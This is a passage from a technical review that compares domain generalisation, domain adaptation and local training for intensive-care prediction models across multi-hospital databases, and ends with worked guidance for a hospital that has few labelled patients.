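*When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) directly compares domain generalisation (DG) with adaptation, on a task where the model must also find classes that have no labels in training. Its DG method scored 73.3% on PACS, against 64.0% for CROW, an adaptation method that had access to the target's images. A second adaptation method, CDAD-Net, did better than both. The three methods differ in much more than their access to target data, so the result shows only that this access doesn't guarantee a higher score.

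The two versions of WILDS allow a rough comparison of DG and adaptation using CORAL. CORAL matched the source domains with one another in the first version, as in DG, and with the target in the second. The table gives its score minus that of pooled ERM in the same version.

| Task | CORAL between the sources | CORAL between sources and target |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours at a new hospital | −10.8 | −4.1 |
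| Activity of molecules | −9.3 | −1.7 |
| Review ratings | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Access to the target made CORAL less harmful on two tasks, but never better than pooled ERM. The versions with and without this access were tuned differently. For tumours, they also used different image augmentation, and scores vary by several points between runs. A proper test would train pooled ERM, DG methods and MSDA methods from the same starting network, with the same augmentation and number of trials, and would choose every model without target labels.

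## Hospital evidence and the decision to collect local labels

Several hospitals have released detailed intensive care records, and researchers have converted many of them to a common format. A new hospital can use studies of these records to decide whether to try anything more complex than pooled ERM, and whether to wait until it has its own labels.

### Pooling and its rivals on four databases

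Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, using 334,812 stays from four databases: AUMCdb (Amsterdam), HiRID (Switzerland), MIMIC-IV (Boston) and eICU (208 American hospitals). A network trained on one database could do much worse on another, with the largest drop in AUROC, 0.21, occurring when a kidney injury network trained on AUMCdb was tested on eICU. Networks trained on three databases and tested on the fourth often did about as well as the best network trained on a single database. In the glaucoma study described earlier, however, training on the pooled data gave worse results than training on the best single source.

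The researchers also compared pooled ERM with five DG methods. One of these, Fishr, encourages the gradients of the loss to have the same variance in every source domain. The table shows the mean AUROC over the four databases, each held out in turn.

| Method | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.747 |
| Group DRO | 0.825 | 0.798 | 0.740 |
| MLDG | 0.821 | 0.773 | 0.737 |
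| CORAL | 0.816 | 0.777 | 0.744 |
| V-REx | 0.814 | 0.740 | 0.691 |
| Fishr | 0.744 | 0.690 | 0.590 |

Group DRO was significantly better than pooled ERM in two of twelve comparisons and never significantly worse. But the threshold was lenient (p < 0.1) and the study made 60 such comparisons, so chance alone would produce a few significant results. V-REx was inconsistent. For kidney injury, it raised AUROC from 0.683 to 0.754 on HiRID but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656 on eICU.

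Networks trained on local labels scored higher than networks trained on other hospitals' data. A network trained on HiRID's own patients scored 0.826 there for kidney injury, and V-REx closed only half of the gap to that score. In Boston, local training scored 0.861 for death, against 0.833 for pooled ERM. Without a locally trained model for comparison, a poor transfer can look like a good one. A sepsis network trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 in Boston, but a network trained in Boston scored 0.824 there.

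Networks trained on pooled data also often overestimated risk. Death rates ranged from 5.5% in eICU to 15.8% in Amsterdam, so a network that ranks a new hospital's patients well by risk can still mispredict how many will die.

### One hospital over time

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, treated time periods as domains. They trained models on Boston admissions from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on admissions from 2017 to 2019, predicting death, a long stay, sepsis and invasive ventilation. Their domain generalisation methods were IRM, Group DRO, CORAL, an MMD penalty and adversarial training. They also ran the last three as adaptation methods, using 100 to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019.

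This is one of the few comparisons of DG and adaptation on the same records, although the adaptation methods merged the earlier years into a single source. Neither approach produced a more robust model than pooled ERM. Some models were significantly better and others significantly worse, but all the differences were small. The number of unlabelled patients made no meaningful difference. Validation tended to select penalties too weak to affect training, but stronger penalties didn't help either.

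Models trained on roughly 5,000 to 7,000 labelled patients from 2017–2019 beat those trained on the earlier years by up to 0.071 in AUROC, though not always when predicting death or ventilation. The clinical effect of never updating a model was modest. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, a model trained on 2008–2010 data missed about one more sepsis case in 2017–2019 than in 2008–2010.

### Larger gains on eICU

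*Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for DG. Its method, UdonCare, defines domains by patients' diseases instead of by hospital. It merges related diagnoses using the standard hierarchy of disease codes, then removes the part of each patient's features associated with those groups. In one test, models trained on eICU hospitals in three American regions predicted readmission in the Midwest. The AUROC was 0.513 with ordinary training, 0.543 with DANN, 0.583 with IRM and 0.621 with UdonCare. A model trained on Midwestern patients scored 0.693.

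All eight specialised methods beat ordinary training, which conflicts with the two studies above. A weak baseline may explain this, since 0.513 is barely better than guessing. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* had earlier found that ordinary models transferred well between eICU's regions. However, Hu and colleagues described patients only by diagnosis and treatment codes, which may transfer less well than vital signs and laboratory values. Running the methods of all three studies on the same inputs, with equal tuning, would help settle the question.

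An overlapping group reports similar success with domain adaptation. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe ExtraCare in *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare*. The method aligns source and target features and keeps the domain-specific remainder in a separate component, so that clinicians can inspect what the model does not use. They report better accuracy than most feature-alignment methods on two sets of health records. ExtraCare assumes pure covariate shift, so it cannot correct for a hospital with a different admission rule.

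### Anchor methods on nine databases

Londschien and colleagues tested anchor regression and anchor boosting on data from 400,000 patients in nine databases on three continents. Six of these formed the core: the four above, an older set of Boston records (MIMIC-III) and SICdb from Salzburg. They set the other three aside in advance as the most dissimilar. NWICU covers 12 hospitals around Chicago and has sparser records, PICdb comes from a Chinese children's hospital, and the database from Zigong, also in China, includes only patients with a suspected infection. They trained on the other five core databases when the target was a core database, and on all six when it was one of the dissimilar three.

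The four tasks were to predict circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, the blood level of lactate 4 hours ahead, and the blood level of creatinine 24 hours ahead. Lactate helps to define circulatory failure, and creatinine helps to define acute kidney injury.

For creatinine, anchor boosting cut squared error by about 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by about 3% on PICdb. Linear anchor regression gained 1% to 3% on SICdb, Zigong and PICdb. For kidney injury, anchor boosting improved AUPRC (the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all levels of sensitivity) by about 1% on some targets and 4% on PICdb. Results for lactate and circulatory failure were mixed, with gains on some targets, often the dissimilar ones.

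A 1% gain can match the effect of training on many more patients, because a model's error falls slowly once it has a reasonable amount of data. Suppose a local model's squared error is 0.100 + 0.1/√n after training on n patients. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 patients lowers it from 0.1032 to 0.1022, or by 1%. Londschien and colleagues used real learning curves to convert gains into numbers of patients. They trained models on increasing numbers of target patients and found how many it took to match the external model. On MIMIC-III, matching the best anchor boosting model for creatinine took about twice as many patients as matching the model without the anchor penalty. On PICdb, a local model trained on fewer than 100 patients matched any of the external models, so the 3% gain there was equivalent to very few extra patients.

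These gains depend on a well-chosen γ, the strength of the anchor penalty. Cross-validation across the core databases gave too low a value for the most dissimilar targets, so a developer without labels from PICdb would probably have missed part of the gain there, where it was largest. The choice of anchor mattered less. The linear method could still improve lactate predictions on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb when diagnosis codes replaced the database's identity as the anchor, even though hospitals assign these codes at the end of a stay, which violates the theory's assumptions.

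The anchor results look more favourable to DG than those of Rockenschaub and colleagues, partly because the measures differ. The anchor penalty acts on the average error in each database. Correcting that average reduces squared error but leaves AUROC unchanged, because it doesn't alter the ranking of patients. This can't fully explain the difference, since AUPRC also depends only on ranking. But a gain of 1% would be hard to detect among the neural networks in the earlier study, whose AUROCs often had standard errors of 0.003 to 0.01.

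### Three regimes

Londschien and colleagues then asked what a hospital should do with a few labelled patients of its own. One option is to refit the external model. For a linear model with external coefficients β_source, they minimise

$$\sum_{i\in\text{local}}(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\alpha\,\lVert\beta-\beta_{\text{source}}\rVert^2$$

A large α keeps the model close to the external one, and with α = 0 the external model has no influence. Suppose there is one covariate with variance 1, the external slope is 0.6, the slope fitted to the local data alone is 0.2, and α is 300. With 300 local patients the refitted slope is 0.40, and with 3,000 it is 0.24. The method for boosted trees keeps each tree's splits and moves its leaf values part of the way towards those estimated from the local data. A leaf that no local patient reaches keeps its old value. In both cases, cross-validation on the local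 patients determines how close the model stays to the external one.

Comparing the external model, the refitted model and a purely local model at each sample size gives three regimes:

1. With very few labelled local patients, the external model is best unchanged, because refitting mostly adds noise.
2. With more, the refitted model is best.
3. With a large number, a model trained only on local patients is best, and the external data add nothing.

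The *value* of the external data is the number of local patients needed for a purely local model to match the unchanged external one. This number normally falls within the second regime, so a hospital with more local patients than this can still gain from refitting.

For eICU, AUMCdb, HiRID, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the database and task. They added nothing once data from about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. SICdb was more like NWICU than like the other core databases. The results were more extreme for SICdb and the three dissimilar databases. On PICdb, the external data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine.

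Children normally have lower creatinine than adults, which probably explains part of the PICdb result. Typical creatinine values in PICdb were 40% to 50% below those in the core databases. But typical lactate values were within the core range, so a different average level of the outcome isn't the only problem. The labels for kidney injury and circulatory failure also differ somewhat. PICdb rarely records urine output or mean blood pressure, so the researchers had to count missing measurements as normal when deciding that a patient did not have either condition.

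The upper transition points are less certain than the lower ones. Only 8,946 patients in AUMCdb had usable creatinine data, so any transition point above that number comes from extending a fitted curve. eICU is a sample of more than 200 hospitals, so its "local" patients do not come from a single hospital.

In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) trained a logistic regression on half of 46 eICU hospitals to predict death and tested it on the rest. At the largest test hospital, this pooled model scored an AUROC of 0.849. A local model scored 0.614 at first and 0.796 with 2,400 patients, so matching the pooled model there would have taken more than 2,400 local patients. This agrees with Londschien and colleagues' range, and two other hospitals showed a similar pattern. Across all the test hospitals, the pooled model's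 AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, though some of this spread is chance, because the smallest hospitals had only about 500 stays. Rescaling each hospital's covariates by its own averages and standard deviations, a simple form of adaptation without labels, made no noticeable difference.

### More external data or more local data

The largest model in this field is ICareFM, which Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2026) present in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*. It learned from 650,000 stays in the United States, Europe and China, with a training objective based on the time until clinical events. The paper reports that ICareFM consistently outperformed conventional models, including when transferred to unseen hospitals. According to Londschien and colleagues, it performed about as well at a new site as a model trained on several thousand local patients, which is similar to their own estimates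 for much simpler models.

Under the paper's square-root scaling law, quadrupling the external data gives about the same gain as doubling the local data. If external data are worth 2,000 local patients, four times as much would be worth about 4,000. For an unusual hospital where 400,000 external patients are worth only 100 local ones, raising that value to 1,000 would take a hundred times as much external data, or 40 million patients. That is far more than any existing dataset contains, so the law may not hold there, but the calculation shows why a children's unit would do better to collect its own labels.

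Most studies of pretraining find that external data matter less as local data grow. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) pretrained a network on pooled databases and fine-tuned it on a different one to predict death. The pretrained network beat networks trained from scratch, particularly on datasets of fewer than 5,000 examples. *SLICES* (2026) compared pretraining on another database with training from scratch on the target's labels. On eICU, pretraining on MIMIC-IV raised AUPRC for death within 24 hours from 0.351 to 0.372, but lowered it for kidney injury from 0.554 to 0.532.

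*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compares a European university hospital with MIMIC-IV and concludes that external models or data are useful only when local data are scarce or unavailable. It also finds that logistic regression transfers more reliably than boosted trees or neural networks, which often overfit to local patterns. It advises hospitals with little data to train a simple local model, but the results of Johnson and colleagues suggest that an external model is the better starting point when it comes from many similar hospitals.

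### A hospital with 300 labelled patients

Suppose an adult intensive care unit wants to predict death and has 300 labelled patients, of whom 30 died. If the unit resembles most of the core databases, the external data are as useful as labels from at least 1,500 local patients, five times as many as it has. A model trained only on local data would probably do worse than the external model, so the realistic options are to use the external model unchanged, recalibrate it or refit it.

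Recalibration needs the fewest labels. If the external model predicts an average risk of 15% and 10% of the patients died, the gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The simplest correction multiplies every patient's odds by about 0.63, which turns a predicted risk of 30% into 21%. Johnson and colleagues used a two-parameter version that shifts and stretches the predictions. Neither version changes the ranking of patients, so neither can help if the external model ranks them badly.

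Refitting can change the ranking, but 300 patients are barely enough to tell whether the change is an improvement. With 30 deaths, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, but a difference of 0.01 would still be too small to detect. The unit should choose the strength of the pull by cross-validation, keep all of a patient's records in the same fold, and compare the refitted and recalibrated models by log-likelihood, which is sensitive to calibration as well as ranking. *AutoAdapt* (2026) formalises a sensible rule for close results, which is to keep a default chosen in advance unless evidence from the patients supports a change. Here the default would be the recalibrated external model.

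If a children's unit that wants to predict creatinine resembles PICdb, its own 300 patients are already more useful for training than all the external data. It should therefore compare a simple local model with a refitted version of the external model, rather than use the external model unchanged. The *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* found a similar advantage for local training in children's care, although its external data also came from children.

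The adult unit may not know which database it resembles, but the 300 labels can also help with this. If a local model trained on only 300 patients performs nearly as well as the external one, the external data are much less useful than usual, and collecting more local labels is likely to be worthwhile.

Labels for these outcomes are also easy to collect. Deaths and creatinine levels appear in the hospital's records within days, so a unit that admits 2,000 patients a year collects 300 labelled patients in about eight weeks. A hospital that can supply unlabelled records for adaptation can usually supply the outcomes soon afterwards. Waiting for labels makes less sense when an expert has to produce each one, as with the tumour images in WILDS 2.0, where unlabelled data gave one of the clearest gains. For intensive care, the unit could start with the recalibrated model and refit it as outcomes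 arrive, testing each version on the most recent patients before using it.
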